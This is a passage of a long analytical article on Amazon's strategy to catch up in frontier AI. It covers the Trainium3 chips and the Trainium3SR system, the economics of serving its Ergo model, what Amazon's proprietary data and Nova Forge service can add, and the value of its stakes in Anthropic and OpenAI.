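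It's harder to say whether the July cuts helped. The production line was already more than six months old by then, and Ergo came out about four months later, so any engineers or chips that the cuts freed arrived late in the project. Those resources could make more difference to the next model. Amazon hasn't said how many people or chips it moved to Abbeel's team. According to eWeek, it also eliminated jobs in data services and post-training (the later stages of training), work that a frontier model needs as much as Nova did. If Amazon had only wanted to concentrate talent on the new model, it would have had good reason to transfer those employees instead of cutting their jobs.

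## How Amazon's own chips could help its models catch up

Jassy wrote in a December 2025 memo that Amazon would gain from optimising its models and chips together, but he didn't explain how. There are two main ways. First, Amazon's own chips could make computing cheaper, so the same budget would pay for more training and more use of the finished model. Second, Amazon's researchers now work in the same organisation as its chip designers, so they can learn early what the next chip will do well and design a model to suit it.

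### What cheaper computing is worth

Most AI developers train and run their models on Nvidia's expensive graphics processing units (GPUs). *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) puts Nvidia's typical gross margin at about 75%, which means a chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for about $40,000. Amazon avoids much of this markup by designing its own Trainium chips, though it has to pay for the design work and for the partners who help turn a design into a chip. According to Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025), customers including Anthropic were cutting their training and inference costs by up to 50% with Trainium.

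A saving of "up to 50%" would, at best, let Amazon do twice as much computing for the same money. If the leading laboratories quadruple the computing they put into their largest models each year, doubling Amazon's computing would be worth six months of their growth. That would help a company about 14 months behind, but Amazon would gain those six months only once, and only if it spent as much on training as the leaders and used the computing as well as they do.

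Once a model is trained, Amazon can use cheap computing to charge less for it or to run more computation for each answer. The extra computation can help Amazon's models catch up, because reasoning models generally do better on hard problems when they can write more tokens before answering.

In December 2024 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis judged that Amazon's first Trainium chip and a related chip, Inferentia2, had not been competitive for training or running frontier models, because the hardware was weak and the software poorly integrated. It considered Trainium2 a significant correction.

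### Trainium3 and the UltraServer

Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025. Customers can rent it in an UltraServer, a group of up to 144 chips that work together as one machine. Amazon rates the full UltraServer at 362 petaflops (quadrillion operations a second) for calculations with 8-bit numbers, or about 2.5 petaflops per chip. AWS says each chip has 144 gigabytes of memory and can read from it at 4.9 terabytes a second.

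AWS advertises the UltraServer as 4.4 times as powerful as its predecessor, which had 64 chips. The individual chips improved by much less:

| Trainium3 compared with Trainium2 | Per chip | Per UltraServer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | | 2.25 times (64 to 144) |
| Computing power, 8-bit | up to 2 times | 4.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.7 times | 3.9 times |

More of the increase therefore comes from the extra chips than from the better chip. The doubling also applies only to 8-bit arithmetic. Developers have traditionally trained models with more precise 16-bit numbers, and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* points out that Trainium3 is no faster than Trainium2 with those. To get the full benefit, Amazon's researchers have to do most of their training in 8-bit formats without letting rounding errors spoil the result.

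In Amazon's own test with GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, Trainium3 produced three times as much output per chip as Trainium2 and responded four times as fast. Those gains are larger than the improvements in either arithmetic or memory, so the network and software probably contributed. In the same announcement, Amazon says energy efficiency improved fourfold for the UltraServer but 40% for the chip, without explaining the difference.

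### The network and the cost

Trainium2's 64-chip UltraServer connects its chips in a three-dimensional grid, four chips long in each direction, with the opposite edges joined. Each chip links directly only to its neighbours, so a message to a distant chip may need six hops. The new Trainium3 servers connect their chips through switches, so any chip can reach any other by a short route.

The change matters because many of the largest models, including Ergo, are mixtures of experts. Parts of their networks are divided into many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Ergo has 256 experts and uses eight for each token, plus one that it always uses. The eight may be on any of the chips, so data has to travel in every direction at once. Patel and colleagues concluded that switches perform better for these models, both in absolute terms and per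 dollar.

Patel and colleagues also found that Amazon designs its servers mainly to minimise total cost of ownership, which includes power and upkeep as well as the purchase price. They compared the result to Amazon Basics, the company's line of inexpensive household goods. Amazon bargains hard with its suppliers, and it planned to start with a modest switch that it could get quickly and move to better ones later. It was less frugal with memory, replacing Samsung's with faster parts from Hynix and Micron, which partly explains Trainium3's higher bandwidth. Patel and colleagues expected most of the Trainium3 chips delivered in 2026 to go into a smaller, air-cooled server with 64 chips, not the 144-chip machine that Amazon advertises.

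SemiAnalysis tested that smaller server in November 2026 with AgentX, a benchmark that replays real sessions of AI coding agents. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) found that Trainium3 did more work per dollar than every other chip in the comparison except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin. It did up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar as the GB300, Nvidia's previous generation. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) puts its lead over the GB300 in the benchmark at only 4%, which suggests that Trainium3 won mainly on price. *AWS Challenger* attributes part of the advantage to the chip's design, because Trainium3 can use its full memory bandwidth even when it moves small pieces of data, which Nvidia's GPUs can't. Trainium3 did less well on the time it took to produce the first token of an answer.

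This is better evidence than Amazon's comparisons with its own older chips, but it isn't fully independent. Amazon submitted the results, and its chip architects helped SemiAnalysis validate some of its experiments. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) describes the figures as a preview. The figures also measure inference rather than training, and a chip that runs models cheaply may still be hard to train them on.

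### Why memory limits the writing of an answer

Inference has two stages, prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (writing the answer). In prefill, the system already has all the prompt's tokens, so it can process thousands at once and use each weight it fetches from memory for all of them. In decode, each new token depends on the one before, so for a single user the system must fetch the active weights from memory again for each token.

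The median request in AgentX has about 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. Ergo has 55 billion active parameters out of 1.1 trillion. If a single Trainium3 chip had enough memory to hold all of Ergo and always worked at its advertised speed, the request would keep it busy for about this long:

| Stage | Doing the arithmetic | Reading the weights |
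|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 142,000 tokens | 6.2 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| Decode, 444 tokens | 0.02 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

A chip with twice the computing power would nearly halve the first stage and do almost nothing for the second, while faster memory would do the opposite. (The table leaves out the work of relating the tokens to one another, and assumes that the system reads the prompt in a single pass. Real systems also save their work from earlier in a session, so they rarely have to process all 142,000 tokens again.)

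The reading times depend on how much memory each weight takes up. TrustList's *Ergo* gives the size of the model's 4-bit version as 626 gigabytes, or about 0.57 bytes per parameter. Four bits is half a byte, and the rest is probably scaling factors and some weights that Amazon stores more precisely. For one user, the memory bandwidth needed to write an answer is roughly

*B = A × b × r*

where *A* is the number of active parameters, *b* is the number of bytes per parameter and *r* is the number of tokens per second. Each token from Ergo requires about 31 gigabytes of reading. On Trainium3 alone, Ergo writes 400 tokens a second, which needs about 12.5 terabytes of reading a second, or the full bandwidth of 2.6 chips. Its peak speed on the new Trainium3SR system is 2,200 tokens a second, which needs about 69 terabytes a second, or the bandwidth of 14 Trainium3 chips.

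A server with 64 Trainium3 chips has a combined bandwidth of 314 terabytes a second, more than four times what the higher speed requires, but it is hard to use all of it for one person. A model's layers run one after another, and chips that share a layer have to exchange results before the next layer can start. At 2,200 tokens a second, the chips have only 0.45 milliseconds for each token. Amazon puts the delay between chips at just under 10 microseconds. In a model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer, delays of that length would add up to 1.2 milliseconds. Ergo may have a different number of layers, but adding more chips of the same kind wouldn't be enough.

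### A separate chip for each stage

Amazon announced Trainium3SR at re:Invent on 1 December 2026. LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) explains that it is a system combining the existing Trainium3 chip with a new one built around static random-access memory (SRAM), rather than a new version of Trainium3. Trainium3 handles prefill, and the new chip handles decode.

Trainium3 keeps a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. SRAM is on the processor chip itself, so data travels a much shorter distance. But SRAM takes up far more space per bit, and chips that rely on it have usually held only hundreds of megabytes, compared with Trainium3's 144 gigabytes. Keeping a model of Ergo's size entirely in SRAM would take a great many chips, so it makes most sense for customers who will pay extra for speed.

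*AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) gives the figure of 2,200 tokens a second and reports that models of similar capacity generally run at less than half of Ergo's usual 400. According to LeMagIT, the new memory is 58 times as fast as the old, but tokens come out only about five times as fast. Once memory is fast enough, other delays, such as those between chips, probably limit the speed.

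Few customers can use the faster mode yet because Trainium3SR is in limited preview, with more capacity due over the coming months. Amazon has not announced a price for running Ergo on it, so it is unclear whether the new system makes Ergo cheaper to run or only faster.

The bandwidth formula also leaves out three features of real systems:

- **Batching.** A server normally writes answers for many users at once, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. This lowers the cost per token, but different users' tokens need different experts. A 64-chip server with enough users to need every expert would have to read all 626 gigabytes in each round. That takes two milliseconds, so nobody could get more than about 500 tokens a second unless the system produced several per round. Amazon's figure of 400 is not far below that, although Amazon may use a server of another size.
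- **Stored context.** The system keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation and consults them as it writes. In a long session, this can add a lot of reading. Ergo's designers reduced it by letting three out of every four attention layers (the parts that relate tokens to one another) look back only over a limited stretch of text.
- **Guessing ahead.** A small, fast model can propose several tokens, which the large model then checks together in one pass. If three tokens survived each check on average, 2,200 tokens a second would need 23 terabytes a second instead of 69.

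### Designing the chip and the model together

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, believes that improving hardware, software and models separately might yield a combined eightfold gain, while designing them together could yield a hundredfold gain, 龙 reported in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*. These numbers are illustrative, and Patel's example of the Chinese company DeepSeek is more useful. DeepSeek shaped the experts in its model to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and the model runs badly on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), although Patel considers the TPU an excellent chip.

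A model designer can take advantage of a chip's features, such as its number formats, its memory size and how many chips can exchange data quickly. Trainium3, for example, has circuits for combining 4-bit weights with 8-bit calculations, which AWS says doubles the rate at which the chip can load weights. Ergo comes in a 4-bit version that could use these circuits. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch article, which reported that Amazon had optimised Ergo for its own chips and that it was unclear how easily other companies could run the model at first.

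Ergo's published design shows only limited signs of being tailored to Trainium. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, called its architecture "very conservative", with no innovations more recent than DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025. It has the same number of experts as R1 and uses as many per token, although R1's design suited Nvidia's hardware. One choice does favour speed. Within each expert, Ergo replaces negative numbers with zero and squares the rest. This is simpler than the usual calculation, and a chip can skip some of the work when many results are zero. No other open frontier model does this, but Nvidia's Nemotron models do, so the idea isn't peculiar to Trainium. Xie and colleagues approved of the caution because it left Amazon's team free to concentrate on getting its data right.

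The timing also limited what the two teams could do together. Trainium3 was already on sale when DeSantis took over the models, so the Ergo team could design for the chip but not change it. Amazon had also published its first targets for Trainium4 by then. In September 2026, DeSantis said that leading AI customers and Amazon's own expanded research had both influenced Trainium2, Trainium3 and the plans for Trainium4 (Amazon, 2026). That is a reasonable way to develop chips, but it doesn't require a single organisation. Trainium3SR is a more promising example of the teams working together, since Amazon unveiled it and Ergo on the same day.

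Trainium4 could make a larger difference. Amazon originally promised at least six times Trainium3's performance with 4-bit numbers, three times with 8-bit numbers and four times the memory bandwidth. It now expects ten times the computing power, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026), which doesn't specify the number format. But Amazon plans to launch the chip in the second half of 2027, so any model that fulfils DeSantis's hope by his target date of June 2027 will have to use Amazon's existing chips or Nvidia's.

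### Anthropic has the same chips

Anthropic, one of the two companies Amazon is trying to catch, is also Trainium's most important customer. Amazon connected more than 500,000 Trainium2 chips for it in a cluster called Project Rainier. Chen and Patel (2026) reported in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that Anthropic also uses Trainium3. Anthropic has written its own inference engine and low-level programs for Trainium, so it may use the hardware at least as well as Amazon's researchers do. Its models also needed a large group of closely linked chips, so Amazon put most Trainium2 production into the 64-chip design.

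Amazon gets the chips at cost, while Anthropic pays a price that presumably includes a profit for AWS. But this advantage shrinks when computing power is scarce. If AWS could rent out every Trainium chip it owns, each chip used to train Amazon's next model would cost the company the rent it could have earned. Amazon could still decide that a better model is worth the lost rent.

Trainium will also become less exclusive. Jassy said on the October earnings call that Amazon would start selling Trainium3 to outside companies in 2027, as Xie and colleagues reported. Other developers also have alternatives to Nvidia. OpenAI has its own chip, Jalapeño, and Google has designed TPUs for years. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) found that Google's latest TPU gave up to 50% better performance per dollar than two of Nvidia's chips, and listed OpenAI and Anthropic among its customers.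 Google is the best precedent for Amazon's plan, since it makes both its own chips and some of the world's leading models. But Amazon's chips mostly bring it level with rivals that have cheap computing of their own.

### Training on Trainium

Inference, which means running a finished model, is easier to move to a new chip than research is. An inference team can spend weeks tuning the software for a model that will stay the same for months. Researchers constantly change their models' designs and need unusual operations to work immediately. Chen and Patel wrote that, for this reason, Trainium had historically been great for inference but "not the best fit for research training."

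Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, a programming library, and run them on Nvidia's CUDA software. Moving to Trainium used to require learning a different way to write the training program. Amazon now offers a version of PyTorch that, in principle, requires little more than changing "cuda" to "neuron" in the code. Chen and Patel liked this version, and thought Amazon's tool for measuring where a program spends its time was much better than Nvidia's. They also hit a couple of bugs and considered Trainium's software far less mature than CUDA.

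Amazon still buys Nvidia's chips on a huge scale, mainly to meet customer demand. At re:Invent, Garman said that AWS had the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and would add 2 million more over two years, according to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026). But Jassy had said in 2025 that Trainium already handled most of the tokens in Bedrock, as Constellation Research's *AWS re:Invent 2025 to feature Trainium3, scaling secure AI agents* reported. A customer may therefore use Trainium without having to program it. The customers tied to Nvidia by its software are mostly those who write their own code.

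Ergo could help loosen that hold. Patel argues that Nvidia's advantage now lies less in CUDA than in the popular open models, which were designed for GPUs. A good open model that runs best on Trainium would give companies a reason to rent or buy Amazon's chips. The chip business could then profit even if Amazon's models never reached the frontier.

It's unclear how much Trainium has contributed to Amazon's own training. Amazon post-trained Ergo on a mix of accelerators (chips specialised for AI) that included Trainium, but it's not clear which chips it used for pre-training, the stage that produces the base model. By Patel's account, Anthropic does nearly all its pre-training on Google's TPUs despite its experience with Trainium, which is not an encouraging sign for using Trainium at that stage.

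The case for Trainium is stronger in reinforcement learning, an important part of post-training in which a model learns from many scored attempts at tasks, called rollouts. Producing rollouts is inference, so a chip that makes inference cheaper also makes rollouts cheaper. Anthropic already uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 for them, and in September DeSantis cited rollouts as one reason he expected most AI computing to go to inference. Cheaper rollouts are the most direct way for Amazon's chips to make its models more capable, although Anthropic benefits from them too.

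### Speed and better results

A faster chip doesn't change a model's weights, so running Ergo at 2,200 tokens a second instead of 400 would produce its answers sooner but wouldn't correct the wrong ones. DeSantis's admission was about the hardest work, where answer quality usually matters more than speed.

Matt Wood of AWS has replied that agents work in loops, so a faster model can produce better results. A coding agent writes a change, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. If a faster model lets it make five attempts in the time a slower one needs for one, the agent has more chances to get the answer right before the user loses patience.

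The size of the benefit depends on the task. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the agent can always recognise a success. After *k* attempts, its chance of having succeeded at least once is

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

Amazon reported that on the longest tasks in its internal benchmark, Ergo passed 20.5% on one try and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 72.6%. If each try were independent and a reliable test could pick out a success, five tries would raise Ergo to about 68%, nearly level with Fable. Both assumptions are generous. A model with a 20% pass rate often solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and repetition doesn't help with the second kind. Many valuable tasks also lack a reliable test of success. And five tries use about five times as many tokens, so the user pays more even if the wait is the same.

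Writing faster also doesn't speed up the rest of the agent's loop. The median AgentX request produces 444 output tokens, which take 1.1 seconds at 400 tokens a second and 0.2 seconds at 2,200. The user will hardly notice the 0.9 seconds saved if the agent then runs a test suite for a minute. Even when writing takes up half the total time, making it 5.5 times faster makes the whole task only about 1.7 times faster.

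Ergo was also faster in Amazon's own tests. It took an average of 14.3 minutes on the software tasks in the company's internal benchmark, compared with 21.7 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model. That helps a developer waiting for the result, but Dotson described a larger gap in token speed, with Ergo more than twice as fast as similar models. Time spent running programs, time spent reading prompts and differences in the number of tokens written could each explain part of the discrepancy.

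## What Amazon's own data can add

Amazon's plan to catch up relies on chips and on data from its retail and logistics operations. The Next Web's paraphrase of DeSantis doesn't specify which records he had in mind, how many there are or how a model would learn from them, and Amazon's published documents are even vaguer.

### What Amazon discloses

AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* says the company "may train and test on licensed and proprietary datasets", as well as on synthetic, open-source and public material. The data may include code and, in some cases, personal information or "aggregate consumer information". Amazon's disclosure of the same name for its consumer services is almost identical. The word "may" commits Amazon to very little, and "proprietary" could refer to warehouse records or to practice questions that Amazon paid people to write.

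Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models asked for more detail about Nova Premier. Their *Amazon Transparency Report* gives Amazon a point on only 3 of the 20 indicators about training data. Amazon disclosed its general methods of acquiring data, its purpose in generating synthetic data (testing the model against attacks) and its main processing steps. It didn't disclose the size of the dataset, the mix of subjects or which of its products, if any, had supplied usage data. A breakdown by subject would have been especially helpful because it could have shown how much of the training data came from online shopping.

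Amazon also publishes a summary of Nova 2 Lite's training data, using a European template. AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gives the summary a C+ for both transparency and usefulness. The section on user data, one of the most relevant to the claim that Amazon has special data, scored lowest for transparency, at 45%.

### Four kinds of data

Amazon clearly has the right to train on text it has licensed from The New York Times. In May 2025 the two companies signed a multiyear agreement covering news articles, recipes and the sports site The Athletic, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025). Amazon can train its language models on the material and show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa. The agreement excludes the newspaper's product-review site, Wirecutter, which would have been useful to a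 retailer. TheWrap's *New York Times Seals $20 Million AI Deal With Amazon* puts the fee at $20 million to $25 million a year.

That is cheap next to the hundreds of millions of dollars DeSantis says a frontier-scale model costs, so other large developers could easily afford similar deals. OpenAI already has agreements with News Corp, The Atlantic, Condé Nast and Politico's parent company. The Times was suing OpenAI when it signed with Amazon, so Amazon may have gained a temporary lead with that one newspaper. Amazon also has a deal with the foundation behind Wikipedia, but Wikipedia's text is free to use anyway, and *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* reports that four other companies have deals too.

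Amazon could draw on records from its businesses, such as searches, orders, returns, delivery routes and customer service conversations. It hasn't said whether it trains its general-purpose models on any of them. Privacy limits their use, since many of the records concern identifiable people. Amazon told the Stanford researchers that it removes or de-identifies certain types of personal data "when feasible". A list of purchases also contains little written reasoning. It can help a retailer predict what a shopper will buy next, but it is unlikely to teach a model much about debugging software.

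Amazon has been writing software since the 1990s, and its internal code history should include bugs, attempted repairs and tests. AWS mentions code as a type of training data but doesn't say whose code it is. If Amazon uses its own, it has to keep passwords and security details out of the training set and consider whether a model might reproduce confidential code for a customer. That risk grows if Amazon publishes the model's weights.

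AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* states that Bedrock doesn't store or review customers' prompts or the models' answers, and that AWS doesn't use them to train Bedrock models or share them with the other companies whose models it sells. This promise makes Bedrock easier to sell to banks and hospitals, but it also keeps Amazon from learning from what may be its best record of how businesses use AI. But on nova.amazon.com, a public website for trying the models, Amazon keeps people's interactions and may use them to improve its AI.

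### How data enters a model

Pre-training uses so much text that even a large private archive is only a small part of it. If a newspaper supplies 10 million articles of 1,000 tokens each, that is 10 billion tokens, or 0.1% of a training set of 10 trillion. The articles may be better written than most of the web, but they can't change the model much unless the developer repeats them or gives them extra weight.

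Later, developers often continue training on a smaller, selected collection of text, a stage known as mid-training. If that stage uses 200 billion tokens, the same newspaper archive makes up 5% of it. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. A few thousand excellent examples can make a visible difference, so a company with experts on staff to write them has an advantage even if it has little text.

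Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at tasks, so it needs tasks more than text. Amazon's internal code is a good source of them. Amazon could give the model a program from before an engineer fixed a bug, ask it to fix the bug, and run the engineer's tests on the result. Logistics could also supply tasks, such as planning a day's deliveries within a set of constraints, scored by total distance.

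Amazon trained Nova Act, its browser agent, in roughly this way, on thousands of tasks in hundreds of simulated web environments. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Act*, the company first fine-tuned the model on examples from specialised human annotators, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to explore websites and recover from unexpected events. Amazon reports 90% reliability on early customers' workflows. But because the environments were simulated, another developer could build similar ones without owning a shop.

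A large supply of tasks is useful partly because many of them teach a given model nothing. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at each task, and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to compare. When a model has probability *p* of success on each of *k* independent attempts, the chance of a useful mixture is

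*1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ*

If a model solves a task 20% of the time, eight attempts will include both successes and failures in about 83% of cases. If it solves the task 1% of the time, that falls to about 8%. A company with many tasks of varying difficulty can keep choosing ones that suit the model as it improves. But a weak base model will learn little from the hardest tasks, however many the company has, so private data can't fully make up for poor pre-training.

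### Nova Forge

Amazon sells a version of this process to other companies. Nova Forge, which it launched in December 2025, lets a customer add its own data to a Nova model partway through training. TechCrunch's *AWS launches new Nova AI models* gives the price as $100,000 a year. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, told Axios that customers kept asking for a frontier model "that actually just understands my data" (*Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips*).

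The customer starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. Amazon offers checkpoints saved after pre-training, mid-training and post-training. A company with a lot of specialised text, such as a drug developer, might choose an early one so that the model learns the subject before it learns to follow instructions. A company that only wants answers in a certain format could start from the post-training checkpoint.

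Training on the customer's data alone would probably damage the model's other skills. Each adjustment reduces the error on, say, insurance claims, and nothing stops it from changing weights that the model also needs for arithmetic or French. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. Forge counters it by mixing the customer's data with datasets that Amazon has selected. If a share *λ* of the training examples comes from the customer, training in effect tries to minimise

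*L = λ × L(customer) + (1 − λ) × L(general)*

where each *L* on the right is the model's average error on that kind of data. A change that helps with insurance claims but ruins the model's French now raises the second term, so training tends to avoid it. With *λ* at 0.2, a customer with a billion tokens would mix in four billion of Amazon's. A higher share teaches the speciality faster but protects the general skills less.

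Mixing reduces forgetting but does not rule it out. VentureBeat reported AWS's claim that models customised through Forge would not get worse at basic abilities such as following instructions. AWS is more careful about ordinary fine-tuning, warning that customisation can affect tasks the base model did well and advising customers to test the result.

Forge customers can also connect their own practice environments for reinforcement learning, which Amazon calls "gyms", and distil the resulting model into a smaller one. At launch they could build only on Nova 2 Lite, but they also got early access to Nova 2 Pro and Omni.

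Reddit was one of the first customers. It used its own data and knowledge of its communities to train a model for content moderation, and its chief technology officer, Chris Slowe, said Reddit was replacing several models with "a single, more accurate solution". Amazon's announcement gives no accuracy figures and doesn't compare the new model with an ordinary fine-tuned one. Reddit's experience is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the early checkpoints and the mixed data contributed.

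Forge shows that Amazon has the tools to train a model on a company's private data, and Amazon could use them on its own data. Forge doesn't directly help Amazon catch up, because each customer gets exclusive use of the model it builds.

### Can private data close the gap?

Every major developer can get much the same public text, so once they have all used it, private data is one of the few things that can set a model apart. Amazon's business is unusually varied for a technology company. It runs warehouses, designs chips, makes films and answers many customer complaints, so it could produce practice tasks that few other developers would think of. It has already turned some of this work into FMR-Bench, its internal test set, and could presumably use the same methods to create training tasks.

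One reason for doubt is that Amazon already listed proprietary data among the sources for its Nova models, and they still ended up more than a year behind. Perhaps Amazon used very little of the data it had, or used it badly. Since it won't say what "proprietary" covered, outsiders can't tell whether the plan involves new data or data that has already failed to help much.

Private data is also likely to help most with tasks that resemble its source, and Ergo's results are consistent with this. In Amazon's published figures, Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three parts of FMR-Bench but on only one of nine public benchmarks. Amazon kept the test tasks' data out of training, but Ergo could still have been trained on similar work, or Amazon's researchers could have used the tests to guide their decisions. Either would make Ergo look better on Amazon's tasks than on other people's.

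Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also beat Ergo on all three parts, presumably without any training on Amazon's internal records. If general ability matters more than inside knowledge even on Amazon's own work, retail and logistics data probably won't close the gap on research problems or unfamiliar software.

Amazon's rivals have private data as well. Millions of people, including many programmers, use ChatGPT and Claude for work, and the consumer terms of both services have allowed training on conversations unless the user opts out. Those conversations show what people want from an AI model and where it goes wrong, which delivery records don't. Google has its own consumer products and decades of internal code. Amazon would need better data than its rivals have, or at least usefully different data, to gain ground on the leaders rather than just keep up.

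### Keeping a company's data in house

At Ergo's launch, Amazon made a related argument to its customers. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot, Amazon wanted to offer an American model that lets businesses protect their prompts and data, or "context exhaust". This exhaust is the record employees leave behind when they work with an AI agent, including what they asked for, which documents the agent read, what it tried and how they corrected it. Such a record is close to what reinforcement learning needs, so a company could use it to train a model to do its particular work better.

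Open weights help because the company can run the model on its own computers, train it on these records and keep the result. Matt Wood of AWS said that many customers wanted this kind of control, according to *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* (Gupta, 2026). The article also cites a survey by the research firm Futurum in which 42% of businesses were running open-weight models in production, mostly for routine and sensitive work.

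This control is expensive. The guides for running Ergo start with a server that has eight high-end Nvidia chips and costs $400,000 to $500,000. In one test on a rented server, running Ergo privately cost about twice as much as using it through Bedrock. A company that uses Ergo through Bedrock avoids that expense, but its data leaves its own machines.

AWS's promises about Bedrock may be enough for many companies. AWS already says it won't store their prompts or train on them, and it lets customers save copies of their prompts and the answers in their own encrypted storage. A business that uses Claude through Bedrock can therefore keep its usage data too, but it can't download Claude and retrain it. Open weights matter most to companies that want to build their own model, or whose regulators or lawyers won't accept a supplier's promise.

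When Amazon was selling Forge, it warned that continuing to train an open-weight model without its original training data risks damaging the model's basic skills. Companies that do retrain Ergo face this risk, because its published weights don't include that data. They can mix in public datasets instead, but those may be a poor match for what Ergo originally learned from.

The argument about exhaust also raises a problem for Amazon's own plan. If records of people working with AI are as valuable as this sales pitch implies, the developers whose products collect them are best placed to improve. Amazon has promised not to train on data that passes through Bedrock, and it receives no such records from customers who run Ergo on their own machines.

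## Investing in and selling rivals' models

Amazon makes money from Anthropic and OpenAI even when customers prefer those companies' models to its own. It owns shares in both, rents them computing power, and keeps part of what its cloud customers pay to use their models. Amazon therefore loses less by being behind than most companies would, and catching up may not be worth the effort.

### What Amazon has paid and what it has promised

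Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic in instalments since 2023, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). In April 2026 it added $5 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* reported that Amazon paid $10 billion in the second quarter as a whole, which brought the total to $18 billion. In June 2026 The Next Web put the investment at $33 billion, which was the most Amazon had agreed to invest, including money it had not yet paid.

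Amazon has so far only promised the other $15 billion. The arrangement expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", according to a July Amazon filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If Anthropic's stock-market listing in November counts as one, the arrangement would expire in about May 2029.

Amazon invested in Anthropic in April at a valuation of $350 billion, although other investors had invested at $380 billion in February and had since offered to do so at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also secured a large supply of Trainium chips, which may explain why it accepted a lower valuation.

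Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which said Amazon would start with $15 billion and add $35 billion once certain conditions were met. GeekWire found that Amazon must pay the rest if OpenAI goes public or reaches a milestone that Amazon blacked out in its filing. Under the terms in the filing, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces, Amazon will pay the same price per share even if it buys after a listing, so it will pay more or less than the shares are worth if OpenAI's value has changed by then. OpenAI said in June that it had confidentially submitted draft listing documents but hadn't settled on a date.

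| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's first payments | $18 billion | $15 billion |
| Amazon's further promise | up to $15 billion | $35 billion |
| End of that promise | 30 months after a liquidity event | 31 December 2028 |
| Spending promised to AWS | at least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $38 billion, later raised by $100 billion over eight years |
| Trainium capacity | up to 5 gigawatts | about 2 gigawatts, starting in 2027 |

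### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after selling shares at $83 each. At that price, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6% of the company, were worth about $161 billion, according to a calculation from the final prospectus in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

That leaves out most of Amazon's convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a preset price. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives the prices as about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the note. At the lower price, $1 million of notes converts into shares worth almost $40 million at the offering price. Converting all the notes would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6% and increase the stake's value by about $128 billion. But Amazon can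 convert notes only while it owns 12% or less of Anthropic, a limit it chose not to waive for the offering.

With the notes included, Amazon's holdings were worth roughly $289 billion at the offering price. Most of the increase had come earlier in the year:

| Date | Value of Amazon's Anthropic holdings |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | $74 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $190 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $239 billion |
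| 19 November 2026, at $83 a share | $289 billion |

The last figure treats every note as if Amazon had already converted it, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others, which come from Amazon's accounts. Those accounts also involve judgement. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon valued its notes at $146.2 billion on 30 September, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion.

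Since the offering, each $1 change in Anthropic's share price has changed the value of Amazon's stake by about $1.9 billion, according to *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion* (Liverance, 2026). By 4 December the price was about 45% above the offering price, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026). That would make the shares alone worth more than $230 billion.

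Amazon has said it is holding its shares, so it hasn't turned the gains into cash, but they do count towards its reported profit. *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of non-operating income in the second quarter, mainly from Anthropic. By comparison, AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter from selling its services.

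### Renting out computing power

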